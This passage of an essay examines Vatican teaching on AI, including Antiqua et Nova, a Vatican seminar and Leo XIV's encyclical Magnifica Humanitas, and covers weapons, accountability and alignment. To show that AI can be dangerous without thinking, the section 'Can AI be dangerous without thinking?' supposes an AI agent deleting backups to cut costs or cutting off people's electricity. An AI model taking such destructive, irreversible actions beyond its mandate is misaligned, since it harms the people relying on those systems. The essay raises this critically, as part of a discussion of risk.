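The section on war quotes his G7 demand for a prohibition on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Catholic teaching permits war only as a last resort in legitimate self-defence, and the dicasteries fear that autonomous weapons make it too easy to fight. A government that can attack without risking its own soldiers has fewer deaths to justify to voters and may give up on negotiations sooner. Governments have a duty to keep their soldiers alive, but that doesn't remove the temptation to go to war.

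The dicasteries end the section by asking for the "highest levels of ethical scrutiny" of AI in armaments. This request is weaker than a ban, and many defence ministries would say they already meet it.

### Can AI be dangerous without thinking?

An obvious objection to the note is that a system's danger depends on what it does, whether or not it truly thinks. Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to cut data storage costs, and the agent deletes the backups. The company has lost its backups whether or not the agent understood what they were for. An agent running a power grid could likewise cut off people's electricity without understanding why they need it. A reader could therefore accept everything in the note about bodies and truth and still fear such systems.

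Antiqua et Nova, the Vatican dicasteries' document on AI, concedes that human control may diminish as systems become more capable of learning independently. It also reports that some researchers see an "existential risk", a danger to the survival of entire regions or of humanity, and says this demands serious attention. The document therefore doesn't treat AI as harmless, even though it holds that AI doesn't think. The dicasteries' proposed response is mostly accountability.

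Accountability can prevent harm only if the prospect of blame makes people careful, and it cannot restore a deleted backup. The dicasteries also assume that AI systems ultimately pursue goals assigned by humans. The storage agent did pursue its assigned goal, but it caused harm because nobody had thought to mention the backups. Training can also give a system tendencies that nobody chose, and then the only human decision to which the harm can be traced may be the decision to build and use the system at all.

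*Antiqua et Nova* is less convincing when it ranks malicious people as a more immediate and pressing concern than these "theoretical" risks. It cites the record of human atrocities, which is a good reason to worry about malicious users but is not evidence of how likely people are to lose control of a very capable machine.

### The "Digital Rerum Novarum" seminar

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, chose his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) defended workers during the Industrial Revolution. The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, of which Turkson is chancellor, borrowed the encyclical's title for a seminar with Notre Dame Law School. According to Notre Dame, fifty experts met at the Casina Pio IV in the Vatican on 16 and 17 October. The summary *Digital Rerum Novarum* (2025) describes the seminar's aim as answering the Church's appeal to create and use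 AI for peace, social justice and integral human development, with particular attention to vulnerable people.

Turner, in *Pope Leo's AI Moment*, names the law professor Paolo Carozza as a principal organiser and does not mention Turkson. Turkson's office connects him with the seminar, but it is unclear what, if anything, he did there.

Lisa Schirch, a professor of peace studies, offered one of the more practical ideas when she proposed ethics ratings for technology platforms, like those for food and car safety. In their closing statement, the participants called on companies, governments and people of faith to keep AI "secure, safe, ethical, and under human control". Turner found that much of the statement resembles those from universities and nonprofits. Carozza more or less agreed, saying that each new AI event often seems to start again from zero.

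Philip Larrey, a philosopher at Boston College, told Turner that the Vatican is the only state without a special interest in AI. That overstates its neutrality, since the Holy See's own hospital has a partnership with IBM, but the Vatican certainly has less at stake than the United States or China.

Carozza and the other organisers wanted a middle ground between believing that technology will solve every moral problem and predicting that it will wipe out humanity. This is a sensible way to keep a discussion among fifty people going, but being in the middle doesn't make a position more likely to be true. Carozza hoped that Leo would bring the Church's scattered voices together in one authoritative text.

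### What Leo XIV kept and changed

Leo did so seven months later, signing *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The Vatican published it on 25 May. The US bishops' conference (USCCB) gives both dates in *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love*. In his speech on 25 May, Leo XIV (2026) compared AI with the industrial upheaval of the 1890s and thought its consequences might be even greater.

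In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) wrote, much as the dicasteries had, that AI systems imitate some functions of human intelligence but have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not understand what they produce. Like Francis, he feared that automated decisions about jobs and credit would leave no room for mercy, and he wanted a clearly responsible person at every stage.

However, he wrote that current AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", because developers do not design every detail but create a framework in which the intelligence "grows". Much of what happens inside remains unknown, he added. His description is more accurate than the dicasteries' assurance that designers' processes govern these systems and humans assign their goals. It also makes the objection about danger harder to dismiss, because people can't rule out bad behaviour in a system they don't understand.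 Leo called for more scientific research as well as moral reflection.

Leo XIV was also firmer about law and power. "It is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract," he wrote, and he asked for robust legal frameworks, independent oversight and sometimes slower adoption. The Rome Call does not meet that standard by itself because it has no inspectors or penalties. He also wanted states to regulate data ownership and people to find ways of managing data as a shared good. This would require the largest AI companies to give up something concrete, unlike most of what earlier Vatican texts asked of them.

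Leo XIV's most original argument is about alignment, the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values. If millions of people ask the same chatbot whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, its maker has to decide how far the answer should favour duty to the parent over the child's own life. Even if the chatbot followed that decision perfectly, a handful of employees would have settled a family question for millions of strangers. Leo therefore insists on open discussion of the ethical frameworks in these systems and on shared standards of social justice.

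This is a good point about who decides, but it assumes that developers can reliably instil whatever values somebody chooses. Leo's own remarks about how little anyone understands these systems are a reason to doubt this. Public control also has dangers, because a government could use "shared standards" as a pretext to make chatbots repeat its propaganda.

Leo XIV summed up his programme as "disarming" AI, by which he meant freeing it from monopoly control and from the race for military, commercial and geopolitical dominance. He considered regulation alone insufficient. He wants politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", but a government that slows its own companies may let a rival take the lead. Leo describes this competitive pressure well but says less about how rivals could slow down together.

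On actual weapons, he still demanded human control. An editorial in the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times, carried by allAfrica (2026), paraphrased him as warning that less human control over AI weapons increases the appetite for war. This is close to the dicasteries' argument about war as a last resort.

### The AI commission, and Turkson in 2026

Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Holy See's secretary of state, spoke at the encyclical's presentation. He warned that AI's power is growing so fast that neither individual conscience nor institutions may be able to guide it, Arocho Esteves reports in *'Magnifica Humanitas' a call for moral wisdom in the age of AI*. Turkson is not known to have commented publicly on the encyclical.

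The Vatican now also has an Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which spans several dicasteries. Its president is Cardinal Czerny, Turkson's successor as prefect, according to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of 'new forms of slavery' in AI age*. The commission might supply the coordination that Tighe had hoped for. It is unclear whether Turkson is a member.

Turkson's known public remarks from late 2026 are about subjects other than AI. On 3 September 2026, he visited Veritas University in Abuja, Nigeria, for the launch of a 1.5-megawatt solar project. In an earlier interview for a book on faith and cultural critique, he came across as careful with his words and concerned about justice, the climate and the Church's role in the world.

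There he said that hardly anything happens in the world without energy, according to Catholic World Report's *Catholic cardinal highlights technology's role in transforming Africa's resources* (2026). In his view, God provided the sun, and people need only the right technology to turn it into something useful. He was comparing solar power with diesel generators, so his optimism about solar panels doesn't show what he thinks of AI.

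Two months later, at a graduation ceremony of the Catholic University of Ghana, where he is also chancellor, Turkson called for a new global ethic rooted in humanity. The reasons he gave, according to Ghanaian Times' *Cardinal Turkson calls for new global ethical framework* (2026), were the rapid erosion of moral values and the destruction of the environment, rather than AI.
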